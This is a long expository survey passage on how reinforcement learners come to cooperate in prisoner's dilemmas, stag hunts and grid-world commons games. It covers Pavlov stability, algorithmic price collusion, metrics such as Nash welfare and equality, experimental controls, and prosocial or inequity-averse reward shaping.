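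If learners never stop exploring, a pair can leave Pavlov and come back, so the useful measure is how much time it spends cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, derived a rule of thumb for this case. A pair abandons a rule when noise reverses the order of two Q-values, which is most likely where the values are closest. For constant defection, that gap is P − S, the loss from cooperating alone. For Pavlov, it is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the net loss from a single defection. When exploration is rare, Pavlov has the larger gap if

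$$\gamma > \frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{R-P}$$

The numerator is the sum of greed and fear, and the denominator is what the players gain by cooperating together. Applying both conditions to four sets of payoffs shows how much depends on the numbers in the game:

| T, R, P, S | Pavlov is stable if γ exceeds | Pavlov outlasts defection if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 (impossible) | 1.5 (impossible) |
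| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 (impossible) |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

All four games are prisoner's dilemmas. Barfuss and Meylahn found cooperation in one of the games in the last two rows, and Bertrand and colleagues found it in the other. In the first row's game, grim trigger can still be stable, but it hardly ever appeared in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations. Exploration raises the thresholds further. At an exploration rate of 0.1, their full formula gives a threshold of 0.90 for the third row instead of 0.7.

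The formula was tested on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It was very good at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half the time, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.5. For whether mutual cooperation would take up more than half the time, it scored only 0.6 to 0.7. Near the threshold, one player exploits the other a good deal of the time, and each player is the exploiter about equally often. An experimenter who counts only rounds of mutual cooperation will therefore measure a less cooperative baseline than one who counts every round except mutual defection.

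### Cooperation without any memory

Memory of the last round lets a learner punish defection, but Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found cooperation even among Q-learners with no memory. In their game, two players each decide whether to invest $2 in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they invested. An investor gets back only *g* dollars of its own $2, so a selfish player always does better by keeping the money. Bertrand and colleagues adopted this way of writing the game, and the payoffs in their example are those for *g* = 1.8.

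With a learning rate of 0.05, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the learners settled on defection when *g* was low. When *g* was high, they mostly cooperated, with occasional spells of defection.

Each spell follows the same course. While both players cooperate, each occasionally defects as an experiment and earns 3.8 instead of 3.6. Eventually one player's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect regularly. Its partner's reward for cooperating drops from 3.6 to 1.8, so the partner soon defects as well. Both now earn 2, and because they defect in 95% of rounds, their estimates for defecting fall fast. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the time when both cooperated. The estimates for defecting soon fall below those for cooperating, and both players return to cooperation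 at almost the same time.

The earlier averaging argument for defection assumes that both estimates reflect the partner's current behaviour, but in these learners the estimate for the neglected action is badly out of date. Banchio and Mantegazza call the resulting link between the two learners "spontaneous coupling".

They analysed a simplified version, in which learning is continuous and the players start with identical estimates. Lasting cooperation is possible in this version when

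$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

The limit is 0.67 at *g* = 1.8 but about 0.18 at *g* = 1.2. Some starting values lead to defection even below the limit. At an exploration rate of 0.1, their formula implies that players in the cooperative state prefer cooperating about 99% of the time at *g* = 1.8 and 86% at *g* = 1.2.

The effect disappears if a learner can work out what the other action would have earned. It can then update the estimates for both actions in every round, which keeps them current. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that such learners end up preferring the dominant action, which here is defection. This seemingly harmless technical improvement would therefore turn a cooperative baseline into a selfish one.

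### Why economists call it collusion

Banchio and Mantegazza also describe two firms that sell the same product and can charge either 0.5 or 2. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and production costs nothing. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. For the firms this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price, so customers pay more when the firms cooperate.

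Economists call such an outcome collusion. Bertrand and colleagues point out that economists treat it as a harm to consumers, while reinforcement learning researchers usually treat it as a success. Some evidence from real markets comes from German petrol retailing, where pricing software spread after 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

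Economists disagree about how much the simulations prove. Some say that full collusion means keeping prices high by punishing price cuts. Pavlov learners do something similar, since a defection leads to a round of mutual defection. Learners without memory can't respond to a rival's last price, though Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcome is indistinguishable from collusion among firms that monitor each other imperfectly. Other critics, whose work Meylahn and Schäfer review, suspect that apparent punishment schemes are a by-product of letting exploration fade to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer partly answer this objection, because their learners cooperate even though exploration never stops. They still don't call it collusion, because they would also have to show that firms have reason to use such an algorithm.

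In any experiment, the learners' total reward measures how well they do together and leaves out anyone who is affected by the game but doesn't play it.

### Deep learners in sequential games

In sequential social dilemmas, self-interested learners usually fail to cooperate, as the independent learners did in Clean Up and Escape Room. Morri and colleagues likewise say that standard learning algorithms end up defecting unless a specially trained partner induces them to cooperate. Their test games include the repeated prisoner's dilemma as well as CleanUp-Lite, so the length and complexity of a game can't be the only reason self-interested learners cooperate in some studies and not in others.

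No experiment has isolated the causes, but grid worlds lack several features of the simple game that helped the Q-learners. In the repeated dilemma, an agent can try cooperation with a single random move. In the versions of Clean Up where two or three agents must clean at once, exploration has to produce a long stretch of simultaneous cleaning. A Q-learner with memory also observes its partner's last move directly in the repeated dilemma. In a grid world, it would have to recognise from many small movements that another agent is overharvesting, and its response would take many more steps.

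The same discount factor γ also has a different effect in the two settings, because it applies to each step rather than to each exchange of favours. In Commons Harvest, an apple spot with at least three apples nearby takes 40 steps on average to regrow. A reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its value at γ = 0.99, but only 1.5% at γ = 0.9. A discount factor well above what Pavlov needs can therefore be far too low to make restraint worthwhile in Commons Harvest.

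Greater patience doesn't always help either. It made Leibo and colleagues' agents defect more, but *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports that slow learning and a high discount factor both raised cooperation among Q-learners with reputations. Exploration undermines Pavlov in the repeated dilemma, but *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports a benefit in games where the players' choices change their environment, so all these effects have to be measured in the game at hand.

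### Choosing and tuning the baseline

Suppose a new agent infers its partner's rewards, cares about them, and cooperates, while a selfish, memoryless Q-learner defects. To infer those rewards, the new agent has to observe what its partner did. That record alone could allow it to learn Pavlov, even with no concern for the partner. A fair baseline is therefore a selfish learner with the same record of past play, the same size of network, and the same amount of training. If the new agents share a network, the baseline agents should too. Researchers often train one network to control all the agents, which gives selfish learners something close to the strict self-play in the proof.

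The effect of concern can also depend on how the learners are tuned. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players put a weight of 0.15 on the partner's reward. Their temptation payoff becomes 4.25 and their sucker's payoff 0.75, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and they would still defect in a single round. But the discount factor at which Pavlov outlasts defection drops from 1.5, which is impossible, to 0.75. By Meylahn and Schäfer's rule of thumb, patient learners with one round of memory and little exploration could then switch from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, at a weight far below the 0.4 that removes the temptation altogether. Impatient learners would show no effect at the same weight, so neither result would describe the effect of concern in general.

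A researcher who tunes the new method until it works but runs the baseline at its default settings will tend to find a gap between them. It's better to vary the baseline's discount factor, exploration, learning rate and starting values over a reasonable range, and to report the full range of results along with the best one. Training length should be varied too, because Barfuss and Meylahn's learners took about a million rounds to reach their final level of cooperation. Stopping after the first few thousand would have made the same agents look like defectors.

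The choice of algorithm also matters. Q-learners can learn to cooperate because they keep an outdated, overly high estimate of an action they have stopped taking. PPO, the usual selfish baseline, adjusts its policy directly and stores no such estimate for each action. Bertrand and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods such as PPO to future work, so their theorems don't show whether PPO would cooperate in the same game. Even if agents that model their partners beat PPO, they may do no better than a well-tuned Q-learner with one round of memory. This includes agents that stay selfish and predict how the partner will learn.

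## Choosing measures and controls

Even with a tuned baseline, an experimenter must still decide what counts as more cooperation and how to tell which part of a new agent produced it. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained selfish Q-learners to harvest apples on a shared map and found that no single number described the group well. Untrained agents moving at random collected almost as much as the group ever would, because they left plenty of apples to regrow. As the agents got better at harvesting, they stripped the map, and their harvest fell to less than half its starting level. It later recovered, largely because the agents had learned to hit one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, so fewer agents were eating at any time. An experimenter who counted only apples could have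 mistaken this recovery for a return to cooperation.

### What to measure

**Cooperation rate.** For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Albarracin and colleagues report the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. This can be very different from the share of all moves that are cooperative. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, half of all moves are cooperative, but the players never cooperate in the same round. The study therefore also reports the difference between the players' cooperation rates, called exploitability (1 in this example), and the gap between the players' average payoffs (5 per round in this example).

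In grid worlds, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by counting coins of the agent's own colour, apples left on the map, or river tiles cleaned, depending on the game. Raw counts can mislead. A greedy Coin Game player that takes 100 coins gets about 50 of its own colour, while a restrained player might take only 40 coins, all of its own colour. The share of own-colour coins, about 50% against 100%, correctly ranks the restrained player as more cooperative, while the raw count reverses the order. The number of apples left on the map is also ambiguous, because agents that haven't learned to find apples leave most of them.

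**Collective and lowest return.** Let *R*ᵢ be agent *i*'s return, the sum of its rewards over an episode, in a group of *N* agents. The collective return *C* and the lowest agent return *L* are

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i, \qquad L=\min_i R_i$$

Reward-based measures of cooperation should count only the game's own rewards, not any bonus that an agent gives itself for another's success. Some papers divide the collective return by the number of agents or steps, so 1,500 apples eaten by five agents in 1,000 steps may appear as 300 per agent or 1.5 per step.

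**Equality.** Perolat and colleagues subtract the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1:

$$E = 1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

*E* is 1 when all agents receive equal returns and 1/*N* when one agent takes everything, which is 0.2 for five agents. The formula is unsuitable where losses are common. For example, two greedy Coin Game players have an expected total return of zero, which would make the denominator zero.

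**Nash welfare.** This is a geometric mean of the returns, which Mohamed and colleagues calculate as

$$NW=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1+[R_i+c]_+\big)\right)-1$$

Here [*x*]₊ is the larger of *x* and zero, and *c* is a constant that shifts returns upwards in games with small losses. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm keeps a single return of zero from reducing the whole measure to zero.

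Take five agents and let *c* be 0. If each earns 300, every logarithm is log 301, so the Nash welfare is 300. If they earn 700, 500, 300, 0 and 0, the logarithms are 6.55, 6.22, 5.71, 0 and 0. Their mean is 3.70, the exponential of that is about 40, and subtracting 1 leaves 39. The table adds two more groups for comparison:

| Returns | Collective | Lowest | Equality | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
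| 300, 300, 300, 300, 300 | 1,500 | 300 | 1.00 | 300 |
| 700, 500, 300, 0, 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0.49 | 39 |
| 680, 500, 300, 10, 10 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.51 | 103 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 250 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

Moving 20 apples from the richest agent to the two poorest more than doubles Nash welfare but hardly changes equality. The last group has higher Nash welfare than the second, despite having a sixth as many apples. High Nash welfare can therefore mean that everyone gets equally little, so Mohamed and colleagues read it alongside the collective and lowest returns.

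Each agent's return should also be averaged over many episodes before Nash welfare is calculated, because turn-taking can't be detected from single episodes. In every successful episode of Escape Room with five agents, two earn 10 and three lose 1. With *c* = 5, as in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, that gives a Nash welfare of 6.96, compared with 5 if nobody moves. If the agents take turns evenly, each averages 3.4 and the Nash welfare of those averages is 8.4. The averaging should stay within one training run, because if a different agent ends up poor in each run, averaging each agent's return across runs would make every group look equal.

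**Sustainability.** In harvesting games, researchers record when agents eat:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{t}_i$$

where *t̄*ᵢ is the average time step at which agent *i* receives a positive reward. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. Mohamed and colleagues' plain PPO agents scored 46 in Commons Harvest, because they stripped the map almost at once. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes the measure as showing how evenly rewards are spread over time, but it is only an average. A group that ate everything at step 500 would match the steady harvesters, and one that ate nothing until step 900 would beat them.

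These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents that broadcast one another's reputations to the whole group had higher returns and sustainability but lower equality in a harvesting game than agents without reputations. In Clean Up, the division of work matters as well as the division of apples, so *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) applies its equality measure to labour too.

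### Switching the partner model and the concern separately

To separate the effect of modelling a partner from that of caring about it, a two-by-two design trains agents with both, either or neither. The experiments of Albarracin and colleagues supply all four combinations for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, here as the share of rounds in which both players cooperated:

| | No concern (λ = 0) | Concern (λ = 0.4) |
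|---|---|---|
| **Without learning about the partner** | 0.00 | 0.285 |
| **With learning about the partner** | 0.00 | 0.530 |

Learning about the partner adds nothing by itself, and concern by itself adds 0.285. Together they add 0.530, which is 0.245 more than the sum of their separate effects. An experimenter who ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells might have credited the whole gain to concern, or to learning about the partner.

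The measured benefit of modeling the partner also depends on the concern weight, λ. At λ = 0.5, the rate was 0.829 with or without learning about the partner, so testing only that weight would have shown no benefit. At λ = 0.3, learning about the partner raised the rate from 0.015 to 0.195.

In these experiments, an agent with learning switched off still uses a fixed rule to predict its partner from past play. Switching learning on also adds a bonus for actions likely to reveal how much the partner cares. The difference between the rows therefore combines the effects of better prediction and the bonus, and neither row shows an agent with no partner model.

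### True rewards and rescaled rewards

An agent that estimates its partner's rewards may fail to cooperate because its estimates are poor, or because its kind of concern doesn't help in that game. Comparing it with a learner that has the same concern but is given the partner's true rewards separates these explanations. If only the learner with true rewards cooperates, the estimates are the likely problem. If both fail, better estimates alone probably won't help. Without this comparison, an experimenter could reject a useful form of concern because of a bad reward model.

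In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, the agents that estimate others' rewards and the agents given the true rewards differ in other ways too. Even the simplest estimating agent has a warm-up period before concern takes effect, and they tuned the two learners separately, so the strength of concern can also differ. True rewards aren't always an upper limit either, since one estimating agent produced more in Clean Up than its true-reward counterpart.

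A rescaling control addresses a less obvious problem, which is that adding concern for a partner can change how consistently an agent acts as well as what it values. If an agent's objective is its own reward plus half of its partner's, the relative weights are the same as with λ = 1/3, but the whole objective is 1.5 times as large. The agents of Albarracin and colleagues choose the better action more reliably when the difference in value is larger. Increasing both weights by the same factor therefore has exactly the same effect as making their choices less random, as the researchers confirmed in matching simulations.

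Mohamed and colleagues' control keeps the extra term in the objective but computes it from the agent's own recent rewards instead of the others'. In Commons Harvest, it raised the collective return to 302, from 211 with plain PPO. It also had the highest Nash welfare of any learner they tried in that game, at 42 compared with 30 for plain PPO. Without the control, a similar gain from a concerned agent would have looked like evidence that concern for others helps.

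### Random seeds and intervals

A random seed fixes the chance events of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the agents' exploratory moves. Researchers usually try many settings on a few seeds and keep the best, which favours lucky settings. If 100 settings were equally good, the highest average would be about 2.5 standard errors too high. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 200 apples, the standard error over three runs is about 115, so the winner would look almost 290 apples too good.

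Using fresh seeds for the reported runs removes this illusion. In their main experiments, Mohamed and colleagues tuned on three seeds, preferring settings with a high average and little variation, and then trained agents from scratch with the chosen settings on eight other seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing because the best settings can depend strongly on the tuning seed. They found that researchers rarely reported which seeds they had used for tuning.

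Tuning methods unequally is the greater danger. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), which covers machine learning more generally, reports that tuning on the test data clearly benefits a method if its rivals don't do the same, but rarely changes the rankings when every method does. Fresh seeds can't fix a badly chosen baseline either. When Mohamed and colleagues limited what agents could see, they tuned on only two seeds, and the setting they picked for plain PPO with memory earned three apples in Clean Up, a score so low that almost any method would look good in comparison.

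A 95% interval shows how much the average might owe to the particular seeds. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is

$$m \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *t* comes from Student's distribution and is larger for small samples. With a standard deviation of 200 apples, the margin is about 500 for three runs, 250 for five, 170 for eight and 140 for ten. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, saw the same pattern in single-agent tasks, where intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and settled on ten. The sample size is the number of independent runs. Eight runs with five agents each provide eight observations of the group, however many agents or episodes they contain.

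The mean can also be far from the result of every run. If four Escape Room groups reach the optimum of 17 and four earn nothing, the mean is 8.5. In such cases the share of runs that succeed is more informative. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports this share with a Wilson interval, which still works when every run succeeds. If 50 out of 50 runs succeed, the interval for a new run's chance of success is 93% to 100%. The same formula gives 68% to 100% for eight out of eight, and 44% to 100% for three out of three.

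### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself or the partners it trained with. Cross-play pairs it with agents from other training runs, and stricter tests use partners trained by a different method. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* pairs learners from different seeds to check that cooperation doesn't depend on meeting an exact copy. Morri and colleagues also test their agent against standard selfish learners. Without such tests, a reader might conclude that an agent cooperates with partners in general when it has only learned to cooperate with copies of itself or its training partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models always cooperated with their own copies but ended up in mutual defection with a smaller model that defected.

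A poor cross-play score can also come from a failure to divide the work, for example if two CleanUp-Lite agents have each learned to clean and both go to the river. Both agents' returns and actions help to distinguish this mismatch from exploitation.

### A checklist for papers that claim more cooperation

- What exactly counts as cooperating, and could an untrained agent score well on it?
- Do the returns use the game's own rewards, and are they totals, averages per agent or averages per step?
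- What does the poorest agent receive over many episodes, and who does the unpaid work?
- Did the selfish baseline get the same information, network size and tuning effort?
- Which comparison changes only the ingredient that gets the credit?
- Did the researchers report runs on fresh seeds, and how many independent runs are in each interval?
- Who were the partners in the final test?

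## Giving weight to others' rewards when these are known

A designer can test the effect of concern for others on its own by giving each agent the others' actual rewards during training. A formula combines these with the agent's own reward, so the agent has nothing to infer and sends no messages. In a game with two players and two moves, a short calculation shows how much weight an agent must give the other player's reward for its best move to change.

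### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and a partner who cooperates with probability *p*. Against a cooperator, cooperating costs the agent 2 (it gets 3 instead of 5) and brings the partner 3 (3 instead of 0). Against a defector, it costs the agent 1 and brings the partner 4. On average, the agent gives up 1 + *p* and the partner gains 4 − *p*. For an agent with concern weight λ, cooperating is therefore better than defecting by

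$$\lambda(4-p)-(1-\lambda)(1+p)=5\lambda-1-p$$

This gives the thresholds found earlier. Cooperation is never the better choice when λ is below 0.2 and always is when λ is above 0.4. Between those values, the agent should cooperate only if *p* is less than 5λ − 1.

In this middle range, more concern for the other agent can raise the total reward without producing any mutual cooperation, which can mislead an experimenter who measures only one of the two. At λ = 0.1, two memoryless agents both defect and get 2 in total. At λ = 0.3, they can settle into a stable pattern in which one always exploits the other. The total rises to 5, but the exploited agent gets nothing and the two still never cooperate in the same round.

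### The threshold in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, concern has to overcome doubt about the partner. Suppose two hunters get 4 each for hunting together and 2 each for foraging together. If only one hunts, it gets −1 and the forager gets 3. The same calculation gives hunting an advantage of 4*p* + 4λ − 3, where *p* is now the probability that the partner hunts. The agent should hunt if

$$p>\tfrac{3}{4}-\lambda$$

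A selfish agent hunts only if it is more than 75% sure its partner will hunt. An agent that weights both rewards equally needs to be only 25% sure, because it also counts the 5 points that a hunting partner loses if the agent stays behind to forage.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, derived the general formula. Write *h* for the payoff from hunting together, *g* for hunting alone, *c* for foraging beside a hunter and *m* for foraging together, with *h* > *c* ≥ *m* > *g*. The agent hunts if *p* exceeds

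$$p^*=\frac{(m-g)-\lambda(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}$$

The threshold matters because learners reinforce each other's expectations. If both start out more confident than *p*\* requires, both hunt, each sees the other hunting, and their confidence grows. If both start below it, both forage and their confidence falls. If only one is above it, the result depends on how each of them learns. Suppose the two starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the payoffs above, the chances are:

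| | Both start above their threshold | Both start below | One above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 1/16 | 9/16 | 6/16 |
| One selfish, one with λ = 0.5 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 10/16 |
| Both with λ = 0.5 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 6/16 |

Even one concerned agent cuts the chance of certain failure from 9/16 to 3/16. But equal weighting, which removes the prisoner's dilemma, leaves this stag hunt with two stable outcomes. An agent that cares about the pair's total has good reason not to hunt alone, because doing so lowers the total from 4 to 2. Hunting is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does only above λ = 0.75.

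### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared selfish agents with agents they call fully prosocial, which have λ = 0.5. They avoided higher weights because an agent with λ near 1 may give up a lot of its own reward for a small gain to its partner. At 0.5 or below, an agent gives up reward only if the two agents' combined reward doesn't fall.

Their learners adjusted their policies directly, as PPO does. In the two-player matrix game, hunting together gave each player a reward of 2 and foraging always gave 1, while the researchers varied the payoff for hunting alone. With these rewards, equal weighting halves *p*\* however bad that payoff is. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both so, although neither guaranteed that the pair would hunt.

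The result depended on who was connected to whom. Five agents each chose one action and played it against all their neighbours. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all the agents were neighbours, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

In the weak-link game, each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. The players coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the multiplier was high. One likely reason is that a player's extra effort helps the others only if that player's effort is the single lowest, so a prosocial player usually has no more reason to try harder than a selfish one.

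The experiments also included games on a five-by-five grid. In one of these, called Harvest but different from Commons Harvest, a young plant gives a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 to both agents. One prosocial agent was enough to help, because if one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too.

In the grid version of the stag hunt, two agents that reach the stag together get 5 each, and an agent that reaches it alone is penalized. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, so early in training that agent tends to meet it alone. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag, and making only one agent prosocial had little effect. Caring about the other's reward can make hunting the stag worthwhile, but the agents still have to discover this by trial and error.

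These experiments measured the agent's own payoff as well as the pair's outcome. In a stag hunt, a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward may therefore want to make it prosocial, provided the partner can learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this doesn't hold in social dilemmas where a partner can exploit a prosocial agent.

### Guilt and envy

Economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different social preference in 1999, based on differences between players instead of their total reward. In a group of *N* players, player *i* values an outcome at

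$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The weight α penalises the player for getting less reward than others, and β penalises it for getting more. Hughes and colleagues call these envy and guilt for short, but treat them as very simplified models of the emotions.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, guilt reduces the value of exploiting a cooperator to 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, while defecting against one is still worth 1. Guilt can therefore make an agent return cooperation, but neither α nor β can make it cooperate with a defector. Enough guilt turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, where agents need others to cooperate too, whereas a moderate concern weight turns it into a snowdrift game.

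Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to games with many steps. Agents rarely eat apples at exactly the same moment, so comparing single rewards would make an agent guilty at one step and envious at the next. Instead, each agent has a running score *e*, which fades over time:

$$e_j^{t}=k\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^{t}$$

The social terms compare these scores instead of the rewards. The scores fade by a factor *k*, a little below 1, at each step. Every agent observes every other agent's score at each step. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even a guilt weight of 0.05 can have a large effect, because the penalty recurs at each step while the score fades. If *k* were 0.95, an apple would add 1 to its eater's score at the first step, 0.95 at the second, 0.90 at the third and so on, for a sum of 20. For an agent that stayed ahead of all the others, the total penalty would be 0.05 × 20 =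 1, the full value of the apple.

The researchers trained groups of five agents with A3C, an older method that also adjusts the policy directly. Their selfish baseline failed in both Clean Up and the original harvest game, the forerunner of today's Commons Harvest. Guilt and envy had quite different effects:

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | large gain; two of five agents regularly clean | small gain |
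| **Envy** | no gain | large gain, even with one envious agent out of five |

In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. An envious agent can fine whoever is ahead of it, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to the agent that was fined.

In the harvest game, guilt doesn't teach restraint well because the penalty depends on who is near apples, which changes quickly. Envy works through punishment. When an agent strips a patch and gets ahead of the others, an envious agent fines it, and it learns to eat less. Each fine removes reward worth 51 apples, counting both agents' losses. Hughes and colleagues found that agents ate far more apples sustainably, but that fines used up a large share of the gain.

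The benefit also depended on timing, and it disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up or the envy signal in the harvest game. Part of the advantage over the selfish baseline therefore comes from warning the agent long before the apples run out. A selfish learner might also do better with an early signal about future shortages, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concern for others.

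Envious agents give weight to others' rewards but have hardly any concern for others. In a small test game, one player had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button to destroy the richer player's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. In another game, guilty agents gave away apples from their own supply, which a selfish agent would never do.

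### Aiming for a share of the reward

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives a standard form, a weighted sum of one's own reward and others' rewards, which is a concern weight in all but name. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the same term for something different. Their agents aim for a particular split of the reward, which they express as an angle:

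$$\theta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right),\qquad U_i=r_i-w\,\big|\theta^{\text{target}}-\theta\big|$$

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if its reward equals the others' average, and 90° if only the others get any. The weight *w* sets the size of the penalty for departing from the target.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a harvest game in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target. In others, the targets varied around an average. The table shows part of the results:

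| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

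Agents with a 45° target did hardly better than selfish ones in Clean Up. This may be because the social term in the formula rewards an equal split without rewarding a larger total, since one apple each and a hundred apples each both give an angle of 45°. The target is therefore quite different from a concern weight of 0.5, which does reward a larger total, although both count as "prosocial" in the literature.

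The populations with a 90° target earned much more reward in total but shared it very unevenly. Even if every agent wants the others to have the reward, some agents have to collect it. A few agents specialised in eating apples, while most of the rest did the work or held back. Judged by collective return alone, these populations would look like the best solution to HarvestPatch.

McKee and colleagues conclude that a diversity of preferences produces better all-round agents, and mixed populations had higher median returns in both games. But the best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, while the uniform ones had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°. Without a population in which every agent aims for 75°, it's hard to tell whether the variety or the angle raised returns. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing the targets changed little. The researchers also chose *w* using only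 altruistic populations, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

Within two of the mixed populations, agents with higher targets behaved more cooperatively. They left more of the last apples in HarvestPatch and cleaned more in Clean Up. They also tended to go clean while they could still see apples, instead of waiting for the supply to run out.

### How much concern a grid world needs

Later work turned the size of the weights from a setting to tune into something to measure. Willis and colleagues let each of *n* agents keep a share *s* of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

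$$R_i'=s\,R_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

With two players, 1 − *s* is the concern weight λ. The researchers first trained seven PPO agents to play selfishly and then lowered *s* in stages, to find the point at which even agents with selfish habits would change course. The collective returns near that point, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Share kept, *s* | Weight on another's apple, if one's own counts as 1 | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
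|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The return rises abruptly in Commons Harvest, with no further gain from concern beyond 0.40, and more gradually in Clean Up. Willis and colleagues put the largest share that agents can keep at 0.29 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 in Clean Up. The Clean Up figure is less secure because they ruled out 0.29 on a *p*-value of 0.06, using a cutoff of 0.1. The more common cutoff of 0.05 would have given 0.29 for both games.

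The threshold also depends on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate with somewhat less reward sharing, though more slowly. In the mushroom game, where the selfish agents' incentives weren't the problem, sharing rewards brought no improvement.

Weighting all other agents' rewards equally can also put weight where it isn't needed. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a game for three players in a circle, in which each can keep 1 or give 3 to the next player. A weight of one quarter on the next player's reward is enough to make giving worthwhile. If each player must weight the other two equally, the total weight needed rises to two fifths, and half of it goes to a player whom the choice doesn't affect.

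Work from 2026 revises the older formulas in other ways. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism with a preference for fairness, so an agent has reason to care about both the total reward and how it is distributed. *Fairness over Equality* reworks inequity aversion and social value orientation for games where agents are in unequal positions. Equal rewards may be the wrong goal in such games, for example if one agent can harvest much faster than another.

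### Language models trained on the joint reward

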